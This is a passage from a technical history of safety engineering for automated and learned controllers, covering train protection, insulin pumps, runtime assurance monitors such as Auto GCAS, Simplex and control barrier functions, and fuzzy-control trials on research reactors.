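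Separate control and protection systems can fail together if they rely on the same information. This happened on the Washington Metro on 22 June 2009, in a collision that killed nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2010) found that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect a stopped train. The signalling therefore sent the train behind it commands to proceed at full speed. That train's automatic driving equipment carried them out, and its protection equipment enforced a speed limit that was far too high. The two functions were in separate boxes on the train, but both relied on the same track circuit.

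ATC measures speed and track occupancy, so it does not detect a train that stays within the speed limit but brakes sharply enough to throw a standing passenger, or stops with a door beyond the platform. The fuzzy controller and the staff have to prevent these hazards. The Sendai subway kept a driver on each train, with a screen showing the platform at departure. According to Woehr's interview, staff also drove by hand once a week to keep up their skills.

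A train can reach a safe state by stopping, but it needs distance to do so. From 60 km/h, it needs about 97 metres at the nominal deceleration in the 1983 simulation (5.14 km/h per second) and about 139 metres at the weakest simulated setting (3.6 km/h per second). A protection system designed for nominal braking would act about 40 metres too late on a train with the weakest brakes, so it has to be designed for the worst brakes the train might have.

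Even when the protection system is separate, the controller should rarely trigger it. If a protection system fails once in every 10,000 times that it has to act, a controller that triggers it once a year will lead to a failure about every 10,000 years. With the same protection system, a controller that triggers it every day shortens the interval to about 27 years. Hitachi's 1976 article called for managing traffic so that trains would not trip the ATC. 大村 and colleagues describe a planned system for busy lines that followed the same principle. Any train exceeding a curve of permitted speeds would brake unconditionally, and fuzzy control would keep the train just inside the curve.

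A protection device that seldom acts can be broken for months without anyone noticing, so separate equipment protects a plant only if someone keeps testing it. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it was not working either, and the petrol overflowed and exploded.

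### Insulin pumps, where no one can take back a dose

These premises hold less well for automated insulin delivery than for a train. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose from rising too high, but too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death. An automated system reads a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and adjusts a pump. Insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours after the pump stops. Sugar or the hormone glucagon can counteract an overdose, but someone has to notice it first, possibly at night. Stopping the pump for too long is also dangerous, because acids build up in the blood without insulin. No pump setting is therefore safe for every patient at every moment.

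Researchers at Schneider Children's Medical Center of Israel developed MD-Logic, a fuzzy controller for this task whose rules imitate the way clinicians adjust doses. Medtronic's commercial pump, the MiniMed 780G, combines technology from MD-Logic with a PID-type algorithm. The PID part adjusts the steady background supply of insulin, and the fuzzy part adds correction doses when glucose stays too high.

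Insulin can't be removed once it is delivered, so the safeguards have to act before the pump delivers a dose. The 780G caps background insulin at a level based on the person's recent insulin use. It can give an automatic correction only when background insulin has reached that cap and the sensor reads above 120 mg/dL, which is near the upper end of normal. The correction takes into account insulin that is still active. If delivery stays at its maximum or minimum for too long, the pump leaves automatic mode and alerts the user.

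These limits give less protection than ATC because they rely on the same sensor as the controller. Suppose a person's glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin, and the sensor shows 250 when the true level is 130. A full correction to 120 would be 2.6 units, enough in principle to lower the true level by 130 mg/dL, to zero. A cap on each dose allows time for another reading, but if the sensor remains wrong, the small doses add up. Only a finger-prick test or the person's symptoms provide independent information.

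Trials have nevertheless gone well. Phillip, Battelino and colleagues (2013), in *Nocturnal Glucose Control with an Artificial Pancreas at a Diabetes Camp*, tested MD-Logic on 56 people aged 10 to 18. Each spent one night under automatic control and another with an ordinary pump and glucose sensor. Glucose dropped below 63 mg/dL 7 times on the automatic nights, compared with 22 times on the others.

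*A comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults with type 1 diabetes* (Bergenstal, Nimri and colleagues, 2021) tested the newer Medtronic algorithm against its predecessor in 113 people, who used each for 12 weeks. Participants' glucose was in the target range 67% of the time with the newer algorithm, 63% with the older one and 57% before the trial. It was dangerously low, below 54 mg/dL, around half a percent of the time throughout. The two algorithms also differed in ways other than the fuzzy corrections, so the trial does not show how much those corrections contributed.

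The 780G received European approval in 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in April 2023 for people with type 1 diabetes aged seven and over. Regulators thus accepted a fuzzy component without a fully independent protection system, but doses were limited, the whole device had been tested in clinical trials, and the user could intervene.

### Reinforcement learning in chemical plants

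Separation suits chemical plants better, because many already have shutdown systems with their own sensors and valves. A learned controller can replace the ordinary controller, or the operator who sets a valve by hand, while the shutdown system stays unchanged.

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa has done this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to get a higher score. In early 2022 its controller ran part of a distillation unit at a plant of the chemical company JSR for 35 days. It had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had previously done this by hand because conventional automatic control could not do it. The plant's later owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023, after a year in which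 the companies say it used 40% less steam than manual control.

In 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco reported using several such controllers together at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers cut the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that removes acid gases, by 10 to 15%, and electricity use by about 5%. Like the kiln and subway results, these are improvements in efficiency, and the safety of the plants still depends on their shutdown systems.

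As with advisory systems, the independence of the protection system carries over easily to learned models, but the number of demands on that system needs more attention. A plant is often cheapest to run close to one of its limits, and a controller rewarded for saving steam will tend to operate there. If it trips the protection system once a month, where operators did so once in ten years, the protection system has 120 times as many chances to fail. Engineers can penalise near-trips during training, count actual trips during trials, and set an inner limit at which a conventional controller takes over before the protection system has to shut the plant down.

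### When only the learned component can recognise the hazard

A pressure switch and a track circuit each detect a hazard through a simple physical effect, without a model of the chemical process or of what a train looks like. No comparable device detects every pedestrian on a road. A conventional limiter can cap a car's speed, and radar can measure the distance to an object, but it usually takes a learned model to decide whether the object is a person about to step into the road, a plastic bag or steam from a manhole. If the controller and the protection system depend on the same model, both will miss any pedestrian the model misses.

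The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking, which was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported simulations by Volvo in which this braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. So a second system can be worth having even when it is imperfect. But Volvo's system also had to recognise a pedestrian from camera and radar data, so it too could misidentify what was in front of the car, unlike a switch that closes at a known pressure.

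A second recogniser helps less if it tends to miss the same pedestrians as the first. If two recognisers each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss one in a million. If the second instead misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the first misses, both miss one in 10,000. Shared errors are more likely when the recognisers are trained on similar pictures or operate in the same rain.

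A car cannot get the simple protection that a train has by braking for anything doubtful, because false alarms would make it stop repeatedly, and a sudden stop on a fast road can itself cause a crash. Uber's engineers had tried to limit false alarms by making the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking hard. In Tempe, the software waited that second while the car was heading toward a pedestrian.

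## Independent monitors that could veto a command

Automatic train control measures a train's speed, not the commands that the fuzzy controller sends to the brakes. Monitoring physical behaviour in this way detects some hazards too late. If the points at a junction start to move under a passing train, braking cannot keep it on the rails. Signalling engineers in Austria therefore had a second computer check each command before it took effect.

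IEC 61508 calls such a computer a safety bag. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009) reprints the 2000 edition of part 7 of the standard, which defines a safety bag as an external monitor that runs on an independent computer and follows a different specification. Its only task is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". It continuously monitors the main computer to keep the system from entering an unsafe state. If the main computer is heading for a hazardous state, either the safety bag or the main computer must return the system to a safe state. Under the standard, the safety bag's own hardware and software should meet the appropriate SIL.

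A safety bag differs from diverse programming because it has a separate specification. In diverse programming, programmers implement one specification in several ways and the system compares the results. If that specification omits the rule against moving points under a train, every version may move them, and the comparison will not reveal the error. A recovery block runs one program, applies an acceptance test to its result and, if the test fails, undoes the work and tries an alternative program. It is meant to complete the task eventually, whereas a safety bag may leave it undone.

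Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer, engineers at the signalling company Thales, describe a different safeguard, majority voting. On their railway platform, three computers vote on every safety-critical decision, so one broken computer cannot act alone. But voting does not protect against a design fault that all three share.

### ELEKTRA's two channels

An interlocking controls the signals and points at a station so that trains cannot collide. In 1985 Alcatel Austria, the country's main signalling supplier, began developing an electronic interlocking called ELEKTRA. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes two channels with different designs. Conventional software in the logic channel worked out how to carry out each command, and then a rule-based expert system in the safety channel checked the result against safety rules before anything moved.

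Take an invented station where a signaller requests a route from signal A to platform 2. The route crosses track section 12, which contains points 7, and those points have to move. A wagon is standing on them. The logic channel should refuse the request, but because of a programming error it checks section 21 instead, finds it empty and orders points 7 to move. The safety channel does not work out the route again. It tests the order against rules such as these:

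- If a vehicle occupies a section, the points in that section must not move.
- If a route in use includes a set of points, those points must not move.
- If a vehicle occupies any section of a route, the signal at its entrance must stay red.

The first rule applies, so the safety channel blocks the order. The points stay where they are and signal A stays red. Once the wagon has gone, the channel allows the same order, and signal A can turn green when the points have locked in their new position.

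The logic channel could also mistakenly prepare a route to platform 3. If that route is clear and its points are locked, no rule forbids it, and the train arrives safely at the wrong platform. If a faulty track circuit shows section 12 as empty when it is occupied, both channels receive the same false information, as both functions did on the Washington Metro.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) report that an early prototype of the safety channel had about 100 to 200 safety assertions. Each was an if-then rule in OPS83, a programming language for expert systems.

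A checker must be fast, because it is useless if it falls behind the station. *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control* (Barachini and Theuretzbacher, 1988) reports that most of the AI languages Alcatel examined could not handle time-critical work efficiently, so the company wrote its own, PAMELA. When a fact ceased to hold, the older language OPS83 repeated the tests it had run when the fact first appeared. PAMELA kept a count of the matches, so it could skip those tests. On one standard test program it ran twice as fast as OPS83, and its advantage generally grew with the amount of stored data.

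PAMELA also had special rules called demons, which fired as soon as their conditions held, even if another rule was halfway through its actions. An ordinary inference engine finishes the actions of one rule before it considers another. Demons suited alarms, but they created a new kind of fault, because a demon could delete a fact that the interrupted rule was still using. The programmer had to remember to check for this. By 1988 Alcatel was using PAMELA to build an expert system with hundreds of rules for monitoring a railway station.

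The first ELEKTRA went into service in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports that the Austrian railway ÖBB took delivery of one in January 2002 for its yard at Wels. It had 188 points, and Alcatel called it the largest electronic interlocking in the country. Thales, which later sold ELEKTRA, still describes two different software channels on its product page *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* and lists the system as approved to SIL 4 under European railway standards. This record shows that a national railway trusted the arrangement for years, but not how many unsafe commands the expert system stopped or how many sound ones it blocked.

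In Sendai, the AI technique drove the train and conventional equipment supervised it. ELEKTRA had good reason to reverse these roles. A sound command that the expert system blocks leaves a signal red and makes a train late, while an unsafe command that it lets through causes harm only if the logic channel has made a mistake at the same moment. Railway safety rules also tend to be conditional prohibitions, which are easy to write as if-then rules. The safety-bag entry in the Bureau of Indian Standards text cites only a 1980s conference paper, *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*, although the same standard advises against using AI to correct faults.

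### When a veto is not enough

ELEKTRA could block a command without creating a hazard because a station with red signals and motionless points is in a safe state. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent state, so a monitor that rejects the autopilot's command has to supply a manoeuvre of its own.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a monitor saved an F-16 fighter over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning the aircraft at nearly nine times the force of gravity. It dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

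Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a terrain map plus a safety margin. If the predicted path would hit the terrain, Auto GCAS takes over. It has to predict because a hazard can become unavoidable before any measurement shows it. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A monitor therefore has to act while its own manoeuvre can still succeed. A supervisory limit at MIT's research reactor was based on the same principle. The manoeuvre can end with an aircraft circling, since it cannot stop, or with a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

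Acting early causes false vetoes. During Auto GCAS's development, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. In a 1995 study of what counted as interference, pilots dived at the ground from many angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the takeover would not interfere. The acceptable number of false vetoes depends on the machine. Lift engineers can accept many, because a door that reopens for no reason is only a minor annoyance.

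Auto GCAS's development tests, completed in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground.

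The system's exceptions show how hard it is to specify even a simple monitor completely, because someone has to think of each one. It must not intervene while the aircraft is refuelling in the air or during a landing, when the pilot means to approach the ground. If the navigation unit fails and gives the wrong attitude, the same manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so other checks have to disable the system first. Monitors can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may cross into forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground.

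A monitor can also enforce its whole specification and still let a faulty command through, as ELEKTRA would if a command sent a train to the wrong platform. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this in a driving simulation by injecting random faults into the high-level commands, such as which lane to take and how fast to go. To stay on its mission, the vehicle needed a check on the commands themselves as well as monitoring of its physical safety. A small trial with a learned driving policy led to the same conclusion. The check on commands also needs a specification, which may have gaps.

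### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to controllers that nobody can verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs the machine. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update software while the equipment was running. The high-performance controller is now often a neural network.

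Suppose a learned model drives a delivery robot towards a wall. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates where the robot would stop if it carried out the model's next command and then braked as hard as it could. If it would stop before the wall, the command goes through. Otherwise the safe controller brakes at once, and the robot still stops in time because the monitor found a safe stop on the previous step. The monitor's calculation uses only how the robot moves and brakes, not how the learned model chooses its commands.

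This is why the method suits learned models. Checking the monitor and the safe controller is no harder for a network with a billion parameters than for one with a thousand, and engineers don't have to repeat the check when they retrain the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller need not be able to do the learned model's job. For example, the delivery robot's safe controller can stop the robot without being able to find the customer's door.

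In aviation, such arrangements are generally called runtime assurance, because they check the system and intervene while it operates. The standards organisation ASTM has published a standard, F3269, for using runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Its first version followed the Simplex pattern. Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a near-term route to certifying controllers that existing methods cannot verify, but they warn that the main controller must still merit some confidence. If the learned model is poor, the safe controller will be in charge much of the time, and the robot will often be stopped in front of walls.

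If control returns to the learned model as soon as the danger passes, the model may steer the machine straight back to the boundary, and the machine jerks between two controllers. Auto GCAS avoids this by keeping control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other systems wait for a person to reset them. Machines with separate monitors can also endanger one another even if each machine's decisions are safe in isolation, a problem that *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes as substantially harder. For example, two drones could each swerve away from the other's predicted path and collide.

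### Changing a command as little as possible

A filter can avoid the sudden switch by adjusting the command instead of replacing it. The usual tool is a control barrier function h(x), where x is the state of the system. The function is positive inside the system's limits, zero at the boundary and negative outside. If the liquid in the tank described earlier must not rise above 100 cm, a suitable h is 100 minus the level in centimetres.

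In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that a system stays inside such a boundary if h is not decreasing whenever the system is on it. A controller that obeyed only this condition could rush at the boundary and stop dead. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the modern version, which applies everywhere in the safe region. For every state there has to be a command u that satisfies

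ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with h. The system may approach the boundary quickly when it is far away, but has to slow down as it gets closer. If the controller's command satisfies this condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies the condition.

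For the tank, let u be the rate at which the level rises, in centimetres a minute, and let α(h) be 0.5 × h. Since h falls as fast as the level rises, ḣ = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5 × (100 − level). Suppose a learned controller keeps commanding a rise of 6 cm a minute:

| Level | Fastest permitted rise | Rise after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 10 cm a minute | 6 cm a minute |
| 90 cm | 5 cm a minute | 5 cm a minute |
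| 96 cm | 2 cm a minute | 2 cm a minute |
| 100 cm | 0 | 0 |

If a disturbance pushes the level to 102 cm, the permitted rise becomes −1 cm a minute, so the level must fall by at least 1 cm a minute. Ames and colleagues point out that the same condition drives a system back into the safe region if noise or modelling errors push it out.

The tank is easy because its valve can change the rate of rise at once. A car has momentum, so h has to include its speed as well as its distance from a wall. With a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a car 40 metres from a wall can stop in time only if it is travelling at 20 metres a second or less. For a complicated machine such as an aircraft, finding a function that the available controls can always satisfy is usually the hardest part of the work.

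### Trying to break the limits in an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of this theory on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. In September 2024 they installed a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for testing flight software. Instead of looking for a formula for h, the filter repeatedly simulated a level 180-degree turn from the aircraft's current state and calculated how close that turn would come to any limit. It then blended the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

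command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × turn command

The weight λ was close to 0 far from the limits and rose to 1 at the boundary. This blend needs less computation than searching for the smallest safe change, but it may not find that change.

The filter completed all 14 tests over five flights, while a human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In others, the pilot tried to fly into forbidden airspace, and the filter kept the aircraft out. In two of these, the filter also had to keep the aircraft above a floor and limit the forces on the pilot.

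The forces exceeded their 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The filter had capped the command, but the aircraft's real controls overshot it, an effect the simple model left out. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter. A stronger filter would have reduced the bobbing, but the engineers wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits.

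These tests are better evidence for the method than for any particular learned controller. VISTA can fly under AI control, but a person flew it in all of them. The filter handles commands the same way whoever or whatever issued them, and a test pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding case. But a learned controller may react to the bobbing much faster than a pilot, and might make it worse. The mathematical guarantee also covers only a simplified model of the aircraft. In that model, the aircraft is a single point, there is no wind, and the nose always points along the flight path.

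Researchers still disagree about which arrangement is best. Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters where abrupt switching would be a problem, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that filters can themselves make the commands chatter and that blended controllers are difficult to certify. It favors Simplex for machines with little computing power. But Simplex depends on knowing the set of states from which the safe controller can recover. If engineers overestimate this set, the monitor switches too late, and if they underestimate it, the monitor interrupts the learned model unnecessarily.

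### Hazards that a monitor can measure

All these monitors need a quantity they can measure, a limit on it, and a way to predict how a command will affect it. ELEKTRA's first rule works because a track circuit detects whether a section is occupied and everyone agrees what "occupied" means. Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's altitude and a terrain map. In both cases, engineers can write down the limit and test the monitor against it without knowing anything about the controller.

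A barrier function h for a car might be the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus a safety margin. If the distance comes from a learned model that has missed the pedestrian, h stays well above zero and the filter passes the command. The safety proof is still valid, but it assumes that the distance is correct.

With a language model, there may be nothing suitable to measure. No sensor reading corresponds to bad medical advice, so nobody can write an h that reaches zero when the advice becomes harmful. Some actions these models take through other software do have measurable limits, such as the size of a payment or the distance between two satellites. *GURU* (2026) proposes a design for engineering work of this kind, in which a rules engine decides whether to accept the output of learned agents or fall back on a validated program. The paper traces the pattern to Lui Sha's 2001 paper on Simplex,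 but the design also resembles ELEKTRA in using explicit rules to judge another program's commands.

A monitor can also learn the limit from data. Test pilots fly new aircraft near their performance limits, where nobody yet knows exactly which combinations of speed, angle and control movement are dangerous. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to learn a measure of short-term risk, then calibrates it statistically so that the monitor can warn the pilot in time to abandon a manoeuvre. The calibration is reliable only if the real aircraft behaves like the simulated one, which is one of the things the test flight is meant to check.

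## Trials on nuclear reactors and what clean operation proves

Nuclear engineers tried fuzzy controllers on working reactors under staged permission, in which regulators decided how far each trial could go. The new controller first runs offline. It receives the reactor's readings and computes commands that are not carried out, and engineers compare them with what the existing controller did. Next, the regulator lets it run in closed loop for a limited time and within set limits. Its commands now move the reactor's control rods, which change the power, and the new power reading goes back to the controller. If the trial goes well, the regulator may license the controller for routine use.

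Offline results can mislead because errors don't feed back into later predictions. Entzinger and Ruan (2006), in *Optimizing Nuclear Reactor Operation Using Soft Computing Techniques*, trained neural networks to predict how a water tank would respond to its valves. On stored test data, large networks did well if they had plenty of training data. In a simulated control loop, where each prediction fed into the next, small networks trained on little data did better, but even the best network was too inaccurate to use.

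### The reactivity constraint at MIT

A reactor's power is steady when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Reactivity measures the departure from this balance. Control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing one makes the reactivity positive and the power rises. Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission, but a small share appear about 12 seconds later on average, when fission products decay. These delayed neutrons make it hard to stop at a chosen power because they are still increasing when the power reaches it. An operator therefore has to start reinserting the rod well before then.

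*Considerations in the Design and Implementation of Control Laws* (Bernard and Lanning, 1992) describes tests of a controller that did not account for this. On the 5 MW research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a simple program withdrew a rod at constant speed until the power reached its target, with a limit on how fast the power could rise. It worked well in normal conditions. In a test in April 1983, the rod started near the top of its travel, where moving it has little effect. The program pulled it all the way out and then could not stop the rise in power in time. In a test in March 1984, engineers allowed a faster rise than they had designed the program for, and the power overshot. The engineers had set the limits for these tests below the reactor's own limits, which the power never exceeded.

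MIT's remedy was a supervisory check on every command, the reactivity constraint. Bernard, Henry and Lanning (1988), in *Application of the "Reactivity Constraint Approach" to Automatic Reactor Control*, explain that it compares the time the rod needs to remove the excess reactivity with the time left before the power reaches its target. The controller may continue only if

(ρ − r/λ) ÷ r ≤ τ × ln(target power ÷ present power)

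Here ρ is the reactivity and r is the fastest rate at which the rod can change it. The decay rate λ summarises the delayed neutrons, and r/λ is the amount of reactivity the rod can offset at once by reversing direction. The reactor period, τ, is the time in which the power would grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its present growth rate.

Suppose the reactor's power is rising toward 3 MW with a period of 80 seconds. Its reactivity is 120 units, where 1,000 units is the amount at which the chain reaction would no longer need the delayed neutrons. If reversing the control rod offsets 20 units at once and inserting it removes another 8.15 each second, the rod needs (120 − 20) ÷ 8.15, or about 12 seconds, to offset all 120. At 2 MW, the power is 32 seconds from reaching 3 MW, so withdrawal can continue. At 2.6 MW, only 11 seconds remain, so the controller should already have begun to insert the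 rod. In a real test in December 1985, which took the reactor from 1 to 3 MW, insertion began at 2.25 MW.

The constraint can override any control law, the part of the program that proposes rod movements. For example, a crude law might withdraw the rod whenever the power is too low. Once the required time exceeds the available time, the controller stops the rod, even if the law would keep withdrawing it. If stopping is not enough, the controller inserts the rod until the constraint is satisfied again. The reactor's separate safety system remains in place, and the constraint keeps the control law from triggering it.

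The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a controller with this constraint for general use on the MIT reactor. Bernard and Lanning (1986), in *Issues in the Closed-Loop Digital Control of Reactor Power*, call the decision significant because the regulator now relied on the controller's design to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, rather than on an automatic rod too weak for any command to do much. MIT also developed a protocol for testing new control laws on the reactor under the constraint, so the laboratory could try many unproven controllers within one well-understood limit.

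### What the MIT trial compared

MIT's engineers wrote the fuzzy rules by giving the operators questionnaires and watching them work. Bernard reports in *Controller System to Aid Diagnostics* that the resulting 21 rules controlled the reactor in closed loop in 1985. Many concerned judgments such as whether the power was rising too fast. In one example, a reactor period of 90 seconds is "short" to degree 1 and "too short" to degree 0.2.

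In *Design and Experimental Evaluation of a "Fuzzy" System* (1985), Bernard, Ray and colleagues compared the fuzzy controller with one that had the same structure but no fuzzy logic. This was an unusually good comparison because any difference came from the fuzzy logic and not from the operators' know-how. The fuzzy version coped better with degraded conditions, was less sensitive to noise and moved the control rods less. It also changed the power smoothly, without overshooting.

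The fuzzy controller did less well against a controller based on the equations of reactor physics. Bernard reported that the physics-based controller was slightly more accurate and responded faster. The fuzzy controller tolerated noise and failed sensors better, but was "very difficult to maintain". In *Use of a rule-based system for process control* (1988), Bernard therefore proposed a modest role for rule-based control, as a backup to physics-based controllers and a way of explaining automatic actions to operators.

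### A year's permission at BR1

BR1 is an air-cooled research reactor in Mol, Belgium. It can produce 4 MW, but its staff generally ran it at 0.7 MW to save on pumping air. According to *Initial Experiments on Fuzzy Control for Nuclear Reactor Operations*, nuclear laboratories treat BR1 as a calibration reference, and its behaviour was already very well known, which made it a good place to evaluate a new controller.

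The conventional controller at BR1 switched a fine control rod on and off, while operators moved the coarse rods by hand. The fuzzy controller used the power error and the position of the fine rod to move both the fine rod and eight coarse rods, which travel together. Ruan gives the thresholds that the designers took from experience. If the power was between 0.2% and 0.8% too high, the fine rod went in a little, and above 0.8% it went in further. If the power was too low, the rod came out in the same way.

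These rules work only while the fine rod has room to move. The full table therefore combined seven grades of power error with five positions of the fine rod, making 35 situations. Part of it, in plain words, reads:

| Power | Fine rod in mid-range | Fine rod nearly all the way in | Fine rod at its insertion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far too high | Insert fine rod a lot | Insert fine and coarse rods a little | Insert coarse rods a lot |
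| Slightly too high | Insert fine rod a little | Insert fine rod a little | Insert coarse rods a little |
| On target | No movement | No movement | No movement |
| Far too low | Withdraw fine rod a lot | Withdraw fine rod a lot | Withdraw fine rod a lot |

If the power keeps drifting upwards, the fine rod goes in step by step until it reaches its limit, and then the coarse rods take over. As they absorb more neutrons, the fine rod can move back towards the middle, where it can again correct errors in either direction. With the conventional controller, an operator had to notice when the fine rod was running out of travel and move the coarse rods.

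The project ran from 1995 to 1999. The team first compared the fuzzy controller with the existing one, then programmed it into industrial control hardware and finally ran it in closed loop. *Fuzzy-logic control applications to the Belgian reactor 1 (BR1)*, a 1998 progress report, describes the offline tests as complete and closed-loop operation as the next step.

Safety rules made it unrealistic to run many experiments on the reactor itself. *Implementation of adaptive fuzzy control for a real-time control demo-model* describes a substitute, a water tank whose level represented the reactor's power. A large valve represented the coarse rods and a small valve the fine rod. In the best run, the level rose from 15 to 25 cm and came back down without overshooting, but Ruan reports that earlier settings normally made it either overshoot or respond slowly. The team could easily try out such settings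 on the tank, but could not test how the rules would handle delayed neutrons, which a water tank does not have.

The team needed permission from AIB-Vinçotte Nuclear (AVN), a Belgian inspection body, to experiment on the real reactor. *On-line experiments of controlling nuclear reactor power with fuzzy logic* (1999) reports that AVN allowed the experiment temporarily. According to Entzinger and Ruan, the controller ran for a year, but only to hold the power steady. Operators still made the larger changes. The trial therefore didn't test the kind of task in which MIT's simple controller had overshot.

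### Feedwater at Fugen and a wide power range in Mexico

Fugen, a 165 MW (electric) prototype power station in Japan, used fuzzy control for a narrower task than managing the chain reaction. Its controller adjusted the flow of feedwater to keep the right water level in the steam drum, where steam separates from water. At low power this took delicate manual work. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Development of Computer Aided Technology* says that development began in 1986 and the controller entered practical use in 1992, after a pilot system. Like an experienced operator, the controller used the reactor's power and the feedwater flow as well as the water level. Ruan reports that it helped operators control the level more effectively than a conventional controller had.

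Water level is hard to control because cold feedwater entering a boiler can collapse steam bubbles and make the level fall, even though the boiler now holds more water. A controller that responds only to the level will then add still more. *Fuzzy logic control of steam generator water level in pressurized water reactors* describes rules that allowed for this effect and greatly reduced it in simulation, whereas Fugen's controller worked in an operating power station.

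Fuzzy control had a wider task on Mexico's TRIGA Mark III research reactor than on BR1. In *Design and Implementation of a Fuzzy Controller for a TRIGA Mark III*, Rivero-Gutiérrez, Benítez-Read and colleagues (2012) derived rules from what operators did between a few dozen watts and full power, 1 MW. The controller could raise the power from various starting points and then hold it steady for long periods. It ran on the reactor's digital console and commanded small rod movements.

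The Mexican project also began with simulation. A new digital control room made it much easier to test control programs on the reactor, according to *International cooperation on control for safe operation of nuclear research reactors* (Benítez-Read, Ruan and colleagues, 2005). Benítez-Read, Ramírez-Chávez and Ruan then built a screen for these tests, described in *User interface for validation of power control algorithms in a TRIGA reactor* (2006). The screen showed experimenters where the reactor stood relative to the safety limits set by Mexico's nuclear regulator, whichever control program was running.

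### Why power reactors did not follow

In these trials, regulators cared more about the reactor's limits than the merits of fuzzy logic. Considerations for the MIT licence included the controller's technical basis, how it would avoid challenging the safety system, and how the control and safety systems were related. AVN limited the trial time, and the Mexican regulator's limits applied to every control program. A fuzzy controller could meet these requirements on one small, well-studied reactor without anyone finding that fuzzy control was safe in general.

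Operators of power reactors had less to gain from such a trial because, unlike cement kilns, their reactors already had conventional controllers that worked. Entzinger and Ruan make the familiar argument for fuzzy rules that the plant is difficult and time-consuming to model. The MIT results weaken that argument, at least for small reactors, because a controller based on a fairly simple model matched the fuzzy one in accuracy and responded faster. Large cores are harder to model because power can vary from one part of the core to another, but that variation also makes results from a small reactor less applicable to them.

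Ruan expected licensing to be more challenging and time-consuming than the technical work, and cites a description of the industry's culture as "not one which encourages innovation in control systems". Even ordinary digital control was slow to win approval. MIT won permission for digital control of its reactor power in the 1980s. Power Magazine describes the later approval of a digital console for a small reactor at Purdue University, which the university presented as opening the way for digital technology in research and industrial reactors. Deol observes in *Study of fuzzy logic in safety and control systems*, a thesis on nuclear plants, that the plants' safety and control systems run essentially without intelligent systems. No trial established how much of this absence was due to cost, caution or lack of need.

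### How many successes are enough

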